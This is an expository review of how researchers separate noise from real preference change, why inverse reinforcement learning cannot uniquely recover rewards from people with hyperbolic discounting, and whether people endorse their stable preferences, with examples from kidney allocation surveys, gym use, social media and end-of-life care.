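These trends are the best evidence in either study that some people's priorities changed, but people may instead have become more careless. Researchers could check by training a model on some answers from a late session and testing it on the rest. Carelessness would make late answers harder to predict even from other answers in the same session, while a change in priorities between sessions would not.

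### Asking twice in one session

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a way to separate errors from real changes of preference. The researcher asks each question twice in every session, with other questions in between. If preferences stay fixed during a short session, any disagreement between the two answers must come from error. Disagreement between sessions can come from error, a change of preference, or both.

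Let w be the share of pairs of answers that disagree within a session, and b the share that disagree between sessions. If errors are independent and equally likely whichever option the person prefers, the probability that their preference differs between two sessions is

c = (b − w) / (1 − 2w)

For example, someone who makes an error 10% of the time will disagree with themselves in 18% of pairs of answers to the same question within a session. If they also disagree in 18% of pairs between sessions, there is no sign that their preferences changed. If they disagree in 31% of pairs between sessions, their preference differed in about 20% of those pairs.

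Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, as did Boerstler and colleagues in their second study, so both datasets are suitable for this calculation. But their stability scores combine disagreements within a session with disagreements between sessions.

According to Birnbaum and Wan, people in earlier experiments on choices between gambles reversed fewer choices between sessions close together than between sessions further apart. They explain this with a model in which a person's way of weighing the options drifts gradually, so today's preferences are likely to resemble yesterday's.

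Preferences may also drift within a session. *Value construction through sequential sampling* reports that people who chose between the same snacks twice in one sitting were less likely to repeat a choice when more trials separated the two occasions. If this reflects real drift, the formula would treat some changes as errors and so underestimate change between sessions. If people were instead repeating recent choices they remembered, the formula would underestimate error and overestimate change.

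Some inconsistent answers may be neither errors nor changes of preference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people may care about how a whole set of decisions turns out. Someone who wants kidneys shared fairly between age groups might choose the younger of two patients because several older patients have already received kidneys. After a run of younger recipients, they might choose the older patient from the same pair. A model that treats each pair separately would register this as a reversal, although the person has followed one principle throughout.

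### Fatigue or a clearer view

The 196 people in the two groups with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and concentrated on whatever mattered most to them, or may have formed a simpler and clearer view through practice. A system should give more weight to their early answers if they were tired, and to their later ones if their view became clearer.

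A participant might weigh waiting time, dependants and life expectancy on the first day, but by the fifth always choose whoever has waited longest. They may have decided that a queue is the fairest system, or they may just want to finish the survey. Either way, their answers would be the same and very stable. A system that relied on the most stable answers would learn to prioritise by waiting time, whether or not the participant believes in that rule.

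Standard tests for fatigue can't distinguish a changed mind from noise. *Valuing informal carers’ quality of life using best-worst scaling* compared the first four of eight choices with the last four, and interpreted greater consistency in the later choices as learning and less consistency as fatigue. But a tired person who adopts a simple shortcut also becomes more consistent, and this test would count that as learning.

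*How Much Credence Does It Take?* cites a review of five survey datasets that found no fatigue effects, but the review also looked for changes in consistency. Researchers may learn little about the kidney study from long surveys. The respondents in *How Much Credence Does It Take?* made 22 choices, while someone who completed all five of Keswani and colleagues' sessions made 300.

The estimated weights are ambiguous too. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* warns that researchers can confuse ignoring a feature with valuing it little. A participant who stops reading the line about dependants and one who decides that dependants shouldn't count could both get a weight near zero.

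A third possibility is that people who feel torn use their top priority to break the tie. When Flanigan and Si simulated people who did this, the learning system gave too much weight to their most important feature in 38 of 40 runs. When the simulated people tossed a coin instead, their answers were less stable but did not push the weights in any particular direction. On average, the more stable answers were a worse guide to what people valued. Learning from the tie-breakers lost 1.1% of the value at stake in a choice, compared with 0.5% for the coin-tossers. In the worst case, the tie-breakers did slightly better, with a loss of 17% compared with 21%.

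Keswani and colleagues have some evidence for the shortcut explanation. After the fifth session, they asked people how much each feature had influenced them. In the two groups with stable answers, people said that more features mattered than their choices suggested, and their ratings matched the fitted models less closely than the other groups' ratings did. That difference was only borderline significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings or written explanations matched the models. People may also say they considered everything because it sounds more responsible.

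### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked people to describe their strategies only at the end of the last session, so the descriptions can't show when or why a strategy changed. Asking after every session would help show both, and would help distinguish a considered change ("I decided that people shouldn't lose their place in the queue") from a shortcut ("I stopped reading the other details"). Even an optional comment box, like the one in the chatbot memory study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would provide some of this evidence. People can invent reasons afterwards, so researchers would still need to check whether a stated reason predicts the person's choices in new cases.

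Confidence could help separate changes of mind from close calls. If someone confidently chooses one patient on Monday and the other on Friday, they may have changed their mind. If they were unsure both times, they probably found the patients hard to separate. Confidence alone can't distinguish fatigue from clarification, because people who take a shortcut when tired may also feel sure.

Letting people say they can't decide would reveal some close calls directly. In most of Flanigan and Si's simulations, systems that used such answers learned people's priorities faster than systems that forced a choice. Having people also say whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference.

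To test for fatigue, researchers could randomly assign people to sessions of 10 or 60 choices, then give everyone the same short set of choices after a week's rest. If people used fewer features because they were tired, the features they had dropped should affect their choices again after the rest, and people in the short sessions should have dropped fewer. If their view had become clearer, they should still use the simpler rule after the rest. But people might also keep using a shortcut out of habit, so its persistence alone wouldn't prove that they believed in it.

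The most direct check is to show people their own contradictions. A researcher could present both of a person's answers to the same pair, without saying which came first, and ask the person to keep one or say that either is acceptable. Experiments on other kinds of choice have let people revise inconsistent answers in this way. People whose answers never change have no contradictions to review, so they need a different check. The researcher could tell them, "You chose the patient who had waited longer in 58 of 60 cases," show them a case where that patient would gain very little from the transplant, and ask whether the rule should still apply.

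## Whether behaviour can reveal the lasting preference

Even if researchers could remove all the noise from a person's choices and watch for as long as they liked, they would still have to work out what the person wants. If the person's plans change as a reward draws near, several very different accounts of what they want can fit the same behaviour, and watching the same situation for longer doesn't help to choose between them.

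### Three ways to use a gym

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University studied this problem in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their main example, a person decides whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. Each takes one step, and going home is worth 0 at any point. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+t). At the start, joining and then exercising is worth

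−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than staying home. Once the person is at the gym, the effort is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is better. Besides naive and sophisticated planners like Alice and Beth, Skalse and Abate consider resolute ones. The three deal with this conflict differently:

- A resolute agent makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it, so it joins and exercises.
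- A naive agent makes the same plan but reconsiders at the gym, so it joins and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins.

With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically. No other kind of discounting rules out such conflicts in every case.

A person can be resolute without willpower. Schultheis and colleagues describe a theory in which people discount because a reward may disappear before they get it, and they don't know how high the risk is. For one simple set of beliefs about a constant risk, the chance that the reward is still there after t steps is exactly 1/(1+t). Someone with these beliefs who reaches the gym with the benefits still on offer has learned that the risk is probably low. They now give the benefits a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4 and they carry out the plan. Two people can therefore start with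 the same weights and make the same plan, but only one will keep to it.

### Three sets of values behind one pattern of behaviour

Suppose an observer knows that a gym member is naive and discounts by 1/(1+t), but doesn't know the rewards. The table shows three possibilities for them. The first is the original example, the second follows a method from one of Skalse and Abate's proofs, and the third is a simpler alternative.

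| | Original | Shifted | Likes membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joining | −1 | 19 | 1 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 | 0 |
| What follows exercise | 30 | 30 | −2 |
| At the start: joining compared with staying home | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| At the gym: exercising compared with going home | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan with exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | Join and exercise | Stay home | Join and go home |

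In the "Shifted" column, the person is delighted to join but finds both exercising and leaving very unpleasant. In the last column, the person enjoys having a membership but gets only sore muscles from exercise.

A naive person behaves identically in all three cases. If the choices are noisy, the softmax rule still gives the same percentages in all three. With β = 1, the person joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. Ten thousand visits would establish these percentages precisely but give no evidence for one case over another.

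The columns differ once someone tries to correct the bias by discounting exponentially. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ = 0.9, the full plan of joining and exercising is worth 8.9 in the first column, −7.1 in the second and −0.6 in the third. Each of the three possible plans is best in a different column, and this is also true without discounting. An assistant trying to serve the person's long-run preference could not tell whether to encourage exercise, discourage joining or leave the person alone.

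The "Shifted" column is made by adding a number x to the reward for entering a state and subtracting x, divided by the weight at one step's delay, from the reward for every way of leaving it. Here x is 20 and the weight is 1/2, so the reward for joining rises by 20 and the reward for each option at the gym falls by 40. Seen from the start, the changes cancel out, because 20 − 40/2 = 0. At the gym, they affect both options equally. But with γ at 0.9 they come to 20 − 0.9 × 40 = −16, which turns 8.9 into −7.1. The same method also leaves the behaviour of resolute and sophisticated people unchanged. The last column fits only naive people, because a sophisticated person with those rewards would join.

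### What behaviour determines, and up to what

Researchers describe this kind of ambiguity by saying that behaviour determines a reward "up to" certain changes. For example, softmax choices between two foods determine their values up to an added constant. Let f(R) be the behaviour of a person whose reward is R. Then f determines R up to a set of transformations T if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) exactly when R₂ = t(R₁) for some t in T.

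The more transformations there are in T, the less the behaviour reveals. For naive and sophisticated people, Skalse and Abate prove that T consists of every change that shifts the value of all the actions in a state equally:

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the value of what the person expects to do afterwards. Φ can be any function of the state. In the "Shifted" column, Φ is 40 at the gym and 0 elsewhere. In the "Likes membership" column, it is 32 after exercise and 0 elsewhere.

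A similar ambiguity exists with exponential discounting. It takes the form R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are. The ambiguity does little harm if the learner wants the best plan in the same environment with the same γ, because all of these rewards rank plans identically.

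The trouble starts when the learner judges plans by a different discount function from the person's own. Let d₁ be the person's discount function and d₂ the one used to judge plans. Skalse and Abate prove that unless

d₁(1)/d₁(0) = d₂(1)/d₂(0)

every reward R₁ has an alternative R₂ that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. If d₂ is exponential, they can choose R₂ so that the best policy is different too. This holds in nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. The only other requirement is that some choice affects the chance of reaching a state where the episode isn't yet over.

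In the gym, the ratio for the hyperbolic discounter is 1/2, so the exception is γ = 0.5. The full plan is then worth −1.5 in both the "Original" and "Shifted" columns, and staying home has the highest value in both. But in the "Likes membership" column, joining and going home still has the highest value, so matching the first step doesn't remove all the ambiguity. A second theorem shows that the problem occurs in at least one environment unless the two discount functions agree at every delay that could arise.

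These proofs show that misleading alternatives exist, but not how often a learner would choose one. That depends on what else the learner assumes about the reward.

### Assuming the wrong discount function

So far the learner has known how the person discounts, but most learners assume exponential discounting. Suppose such a learner watches the naive gym member join and then go home, and takes going home to be worth 0. An exponential discounter who planned to go home would pay to join only if joining were valuable in itself. The learner therefore infers that joining is worth 1 and that exercising, including its benefits, is a net loss of 1. This explanation fits the behaviour perfectly, but it would lead the learner to advise someone who wants to get fit never to exercise.

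In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that learners based on the standard models need the correct discount rate to be guaranteed to find the best policy. By contrast, a learner with unlimited data can be wrong about the softmax parameter β and still rank every policy correctly. At the time, they expected a slightly wrong discount rate to give nearly the right policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the errors and found that even a tiny mistake in the rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment of both problems, reaches the same conclusion.

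These are also worst cases, and small mistakes may do little harm in practice. Suppose the gym member discounts exponentially with γ at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. Some rewards would then fit the behaviour perfectly and still wrongly imply that the person should stay home. But those rewards would have to include values in the hundreds, whereas the largest true reward is 30, and a learner biased towards moderate rewards would avoid them. Mistaking a hyperbolic discounter for an exponential one is more serious, because rewards of only 1 and −1 were enough to mislead the learner above.

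Restricting the possible rewards sometimes removes the problem. If only one event in the environment has any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best. But then there is nothing to trade off, whereas the gym is difficult because the effort and the benefits come at different times.

### When the way of planning is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that knows nothing in advance about how people plan. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. They prove that any reward can be made to fit any behaviour, because a planner might ignore the reward and always produce π. Here are five explanations of someone who joins a gym and goes home:

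| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To get fit without too much effort | Naively, with hyperbolic discounting |
| To do exactly what they are doing | By taking the most rewarding action at each step |
| Nothing | By following a fixed habit |
| Not to do what they are doing | By taking the least rewarding action at each step |
| The exact opposite of the first row | As in the first row, but treating good as bad |

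Preferring simple explanations can't show whether the person wants to be fit or unfit, though most people would find the first explanation more sensible than the last four. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the reward and the planner. With a little extra code, any such program can also generate the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the middle of the table add only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as possible. The last explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the first, so those two are almost equally simple.

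The proof depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express operations such as reversing a sign in very little code. They also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are usually more complex than the others. A full account of human bias would have to specify, for example, how much an arbitrary number affects what each person will pay for wine or chocolate.

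Something close to the second explanation appears in ordinary statistical work. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly but does not explain why the person behaves that way.

A system that acts on the wrong explanation could incur large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever policy a system follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. But the proof applies only when nothing is known about how humans plan, and anyone designing a system for people knows something about that.

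### Evidence that would help

The ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Such a system can succeed by recommending what drivers would choose anyway, so unlike a system meant to correct their biases, it doesn't have to separate what they want from how they plan.

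Watching people in several environments can narrow down their rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. For example, if the gym made new members wait one step before they could exercise or leave, we could distinguish two people who behave identically in the original gym. A sophisticated person with the original rewards would still expect to go home, so joining is worth −1 and they stay away. With the "Shifted" rewards, joining is now worth 19 − 40/3, or about 5.7, so the person joins.

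But this works only if the learner knows how the person feels about waiting. Someone with the "Shifted" rewards who dislikes the wait enough to give it a reward of about −13 would again value joining at −1. New environments also don't distinguish a person from their exact opposite in Armstrong and Mindermann's table, because the two behave identically in every environment.

Knowing some of the rewards is another way to narrow down the rest. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the learner is given the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. With softmax choices and a known exponential discount rate, this is enough to recover all the other rewards. In the gym example, knowing that leaving is worth 0 would rule out the "Shifted" column but not "Likes membership", because ruling that out requires knowing what follows exercise. A learner that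 only has to reproduce the person's behaviour can use any anchor values. But a wrong anchor is dangerous if the aim is to learn what people want. Rawat and Rust warn that the model can still fit perfectly while making wrong predictions about new conditions.

Schultheis and colleagues take the opposite approach, inferring the discount function from known rewards. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that a learner can, in principle, infer both by observing experts who plan over different lengths of time. This method requires the experts to want the same things, which is more plausible for pilots landing a plane than for people deciding how to spend their evenings.

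A system could also ask the naive member, before they join, which plan they would choose if they had to commit to it immediately. With the original rewards they would choose to join and exercise, and with the "Likes membership" rewards they would choose to join and go home. But someone with the "Shifted" rewards would also choose to join and exercise, because the recipe doesn't change the value of any plan as seen from the start. To distinguish the "Shifted" rewards from the original ones, the system would need to ask a different question, such as whether the member enjoys the moment of joining.

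Statements are also behaviour, so the learner has to assume something about how they relate to what people want. *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that a system could treat either a person's words or their actions as showing the true preference, depending on its model of human rationality. The essay proposes counting something as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one, but warns that a system could influence the answer through the questions it chooses. People's judgements of their own rationality can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which of two answers was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

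Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The model of diners tempted by doughnuts relies on such assumptions when it treats discounting as a bias. This is the most practical reply, but the assumptions aren't universal. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A system built on one group's assumptions could misread the other, and more observation alone wouldn't correct the mistake.

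### What a constant reward adds

Most value learners also assume that the reward stays constant, meaning that the same action in the same state is worth the same to the person every time. This lets the learner combine observations from different occasions. If joining could be worth −1 on Monday and 19 on Tuesday, each visit would be evidence only about that day. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where rewards may differ from step to step, the ambiguity includes a separate function Φ for each step. With 10 states and 20 steps, that means 200 arbitrary numbers, compared with 10 for a single Φ.

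Assuming a constant reward can be especially informative about resolute people. What they do in a given state may depend on how long ago they made their plan, and the same reward has to explain all of these choices. Skalse and Abate note that some changes to the reward that would go undetected in naive or sophisticated people may therefore be impossible for resolute ones.

Assuming a constant reward also makes a broken plan evidence about how the person plans. But someone who doesn't discount could also break the plan if they think of exercise as −16 when planning and find on arrival that it feels like −31. The full plan is worth 13 at the start, but at the gym exercising is worth −31 + 30 = −1, so this person joins and goes home, just like the naive discounter. Assuming a constant reward rules out this explanation without testing it, and Strack and Taubinsky's work on taste shocks shows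 that revised plans alone can rarely rule it out.

Researchers can relax the assumption that the reward is fixed without allowing it to change at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets rewards vary over time but can favour explanations with the fewest switches. This would suit a person who keeps the same values for years and then changes them after having a child, but would be less suitable for someone whose wish to exercise varies with how well they slept.

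Even if the reward is constant, the learner still has to find out what it is. The values in all three columns of the gym table could stay the same for life, and all three columns would produce the same behaviour every week. A long and perfectly stable record therefore gives no reason to prefer one column to another. Knowing that the reward is constant also doesn't show whether the discounting is a mistake. One member may go home believing that a free evening now matters more than being fit later, and another may go home and regret it, but their attendance records would be identical.

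## Whether people endorse the preferences that last

A person endorses a preference when, on reflection, they approve of having it and acting on it. The gym member who goes home and regrets it doesn't endorse that choice. Even a robust preference can lack endorsement. A smoker may want cigarettes in every mood, even after reading all the evidence, and still wish they didn't.

Stability and endorsement can combine in four ways:

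| | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | A vegetarian of twenty years who is glad to be one | A smoker who buys a packet every day and wants to quit |
| **Unstable** | Someone who alternates between two equally good lunches, or who gave up meat last week after long thought | Someone who buys a doughnut once because of the smell and regrets it |

A system that relies only on stable preferences will correctly count the preference of someone who has been vegetarian for twenty years and ignore a passing craving for a doughnut. But it will also count a smoker's lasting desire for cigarettes, even if the smoker wishes it would go away, and ignore the preferences of someone who likes to alternate lunches or has just become vegetarian. Its usefulness depends on how common such errors are.

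### Habits that people want to lose

Social media provides the best measurements of a lasting habit that people don't fully endorse. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Without any intervention, their use stayed fairly steady over three months at about two and a half hours a day, which an observer would have seen as a stable preference.

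The researchers gave some participants an app that let them set daily limits on their own future use. Without being paid to, 78% set limits low enough to constrain them and kept them through the final weeks. The app cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day. The wish to use social media less was therefore about as persistent as the use itself, and screen time records alone would not have shown it.

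Habit helps explain why use was so steady, because using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. The researchers paid another group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

Using a model that includes this effect, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and most of the alternatives they tried made it larger. However, the participants had responded to ads on Facebook and Instagram, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. The estimate also doesn't imply that people endorse the other 69%, because someone may watch videos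 for an hour as planned and still think the plan was a poor one.

People who don't volunteer for experiments have this problem too. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that social media and smartphone use are among the activities where people most often feel they lack self-control.

### Who asks to be bound

People who limit their own later options are demanding commitment. This is stronger evidence of inconsistent preferences than a broken plan, because someone who trusts their later self has no reason to restrict it. Strack and Taubinsky point out that taking up a commitment contradicts time-consistent choice, whereas revising a plan rarely does.

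In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) tested whether the people who break their plans are the ones who ask to be held to them. They ran a free grocery delivery service for 389 customers in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Each customer chose $10 worth of food from a list of 20 items, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the order and unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges. Across the study, 46% of customers exchanged something when they had no chance to commit to their original order, mostly giving up fruit and vegetables for snacks.

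For a later delivery, customers could either keep the option of exchanging items or commit to their advance order. Of those who had never exchanged anything, 60% chose to commit, compared with 44% of those who had. The difference appeared in both cities. In this sense stability did predict endorsement, since people whose choices had stayed the same were more willing to make their advance order binding.

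It is weak evidence of approval, though, because someone who doesn't expect to exchange anything loses nothing by being bound. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because those customers may not have foreseen that they would be tempted, which is how Sadoff and colleagues read the result, or they may have thought it reasonable to swap carrots for crisps on the day. In Danzer and Zeidler's canteen experiment, too, the students who took up the commitment were those already exercising self-control.

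The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In Chicago they telephoned a few days before the delivery, and 34% of customers chose to be bound. In Los Angeles they asked in person, just after the customer placed the order, and 80% of those who got the offer that week accepted. The customers and the wording also differed, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts for going to the gym and found that take-up partly reflected mistaken beliefs and errors in judging the contracts' value (*Who Chooses Commitment?*). Some people who ask to be bound may not have thought about it much.

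Sadoff and colleagues also used stable choices to judge the unstable ones. They estimated how much people valued features of food, such as being a fruit or vegetable, from only the items that a customer had chosen both times or left out both times. They used these values to compare each customer's original order with the basket after exchanges. By this measure, exchanging made half of the inconsistent customers worse off, so the stable choices didn't support a general rule of favoring the original order. The method also can't show that stable choices are the right standard for judging the others. If someone picks the same biscuits in both weeks but wishes they didn't, the estimate will still count the biscuits as something they value.

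### Wants that fit what is available

Smokers and social media users can at least say that they want to stop. In other cases people don't complain, because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. On his account, the fox neither chooses nor notices the change in its preference. He contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what is possible, as someone might take up swimming after an injury ends their running.

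The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described cases from India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One woman had stayed for years in an abusive marriage, thinking that abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Another carried bricks at a kiln, where she earned less than the men and didn't have their chance of promotion. She didn't protest because things had always been this way. Nussbaum argues that such satisfaction can't show that the arrangements are just, because a lack of alternatives helped produce it.

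These preferences can be extremely stable. If people are asked again under equivalent conditions, they are still deprived and will probably give the same answer. A more useful test would change the options and see whether the brick carrier still said she didn't want the better-paid work when she could train for it and had seen other women do it. Nussbaum describes women in a desert area who had not seen their lack of clean water as a wrong until a government programme taught them about their rights. They then began to demand better services.

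Adaptive preferences make the table harder to use than it looks. The brick carrier might say that she approved of her situation, and a system that asked her would record a stable, endorsed preference. Nussbaum's cases belong under "not endorsed" only if considered approval requires some knowledge of the alternatives and a real chance of getting them. This requirement is reasonable, but it gives outsiders room to dismiss any preference they dislike. A woman may turn down a promotion because she has never imagined having one, or because she has considered the job and doesn't want it. Offering her the promotion on good terms is safer than deciding on her behalf that she wants it.

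### Changed answers that people stand by

People can fully endorse answers that change over time. Someone who alternates between soup and salad because they like both equally would see nothing to correct if a system showed them a record of their choices. They endorse having either one, but not a ranking of soup over salad.

Asking people how confident they are may not reliably identify such cases, because people often report low confidence without thinking that they could have chosen better. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, found this in experiments with more than 4,000 people, mainly on choices between gambles. Some people are unsure whether the gamble will pay off, while others find the options almost equally good. A learner that treated every hesitant answer as one that the person would take back would therefore misread many close calls.

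Consistency over time can also mislead when someone has recently changed their mind. Suppose a woman who has eaten meat for thirty years reads about how farms treat animals, discusses it with her family and stops eating meat. After a week, her new preference may be the most carefully considered one she has about food, while she may never have thought about the old one. Yet nearly all of her shopping history supports the old one. If her grocery assistant waits for six months of consistent choices before updating, it will keep offering her meat throughout that time.

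### Showing people their own conflicts

A more direct way to study endorsement is to show people that their choices conflict and let them decide what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, most of them students. The participants first saw abstract rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they wanted a computer to apply it for them or would rather choose themselves. One rule was consistency, under which a person who picks one lottery over another always does so. Another was transitivity, under which a person who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C.

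Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions might determine what they earned. To check that people weren't agreeing with whatever they read, the researchers included an opposite for each rule, such as always picking C over A in the transitivity example.

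About 85% of participants accepted each genuine rule, and about 10% accepted each opposite. But people who had accepted a rule broke it just as often as those who hadn't. They resolved the conflicts as follows:

| Rule they had accepted | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six genuine rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
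| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Adding a third option shouldn't reverse a choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Mixing two lotteries equally with a third shouldn't reverse a choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people made changes that left a conflict or did both things at once.)

The second row matters most here. When people saw that they had given different answers to the same question, they usually made the answers match, and nobody gave up the rule. This suggests that people endorse stability in their own choices, at least between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. How much they cared is less clear, because if the two lotteries were almost equally attractive, they would have lost very little by making the answers match.

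Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit a genuine rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about a third option. They found no reliable difference for consistency, but almost nobody had accepted the opposite rule, which left only seven conflicts for comparison. They then tested the rule about a third option on 451 new participants online. On average, people who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The same method gave 71% for the genuine rule in the original laboratory data. The online participants may have paid less attention, since half of them also accepted the opposite rule.

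Changing a choice to fit a rule also doesn't prove the person understood the conflict. In an online study of 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck used the rule about mixing lotteries, which is the hardest to follow. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). Some people may have deferred to the rule because it looked authoritative. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that all experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching".

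Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had a better check on this pressure in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same decision in several forms. For example, students might see a gamble in two stages and later see its overall odds in a single stage. When two answers conflicted, the researchers showed students both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. They also showed pairs of answers that already agreed and asked the same question.

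The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later changed conflicting answers to make them agree 46.0% of the time, but changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. This is some evidence that people endorse choices that stay the same when the form of the question changes. But students were asked only whether the two situations deserved the same answer, not whether that answer was a good one, so a student who was too cautious in both forms had little reason to reconsider.

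The students fall in different parts of the table, depending on the reasons they gave. When they changed an answer, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When they let a conflict stand, they said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough, and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good. The students therefore stood by many of their unstable answers.

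Students did not move strongly towards either caution or risk when they revised. In the simplest choices they became slightly more willing to take risks, but a fuller analysis found no systematic change. They also kept one kind of inconsistency. Some chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and the rate of these conflicts was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. (The paper's introduction attributes this exception to a different rule, but these are the figures in its results.)

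If reconsidering brings people closer to preferences they endorse, their reconsidered answers should also last longer than their first ones. The students' final answers lasted only slightly longer. Between the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, their first answers agreed 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%. Most students faced different amounts of money in the second session, which could justify some of the changes. Among those who faced the same amounts, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, so more than a fifth of their final answers still changed.

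This result concerns whether preferences that people have reflected on are stable, but a value learner needs to know how often people approve of preferences that have lasted for months. Researchers could measure this by retesting people on the same choices over several weeks and then asking whether they would want a system to act on each one, including the choices that never changed, though none of these experiments did so.

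### Treatment near the end of life

Doctors face the same problem when they have to rely on what a patient said before becoming unable to speak. In 2014, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that had asked people more than once about treatments such as resuscitation and mechanical ventilation. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people in better health, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

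This is reassuring about most patients, but a doctor who relied on an old form could still act on an outdated preference in a substantial minority of cases. The review also found more stable preferences among people who had taken part in advance care planning, which involves discussing and recording one's wishes for future treatment. This may be because careful thought settled their views, or because people whose views are already settled are more likely to write them down.

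Whether patients endorse a choice they recorded can depend on how the form presented it. In an experiment published in 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues gave seriously ill patients forms for recording their wishes, some with a box already ticked. When the ticked box favoured comfort over prolonging life, 77% of patients chose comfort. When it favoured prolonging life, 43% chose comfort. The researchers later told patients about the ticked boxes and let them change their answers, but almost nobody did. Many of these patients would probably have confirmed the opposite choice if they had received the other form.

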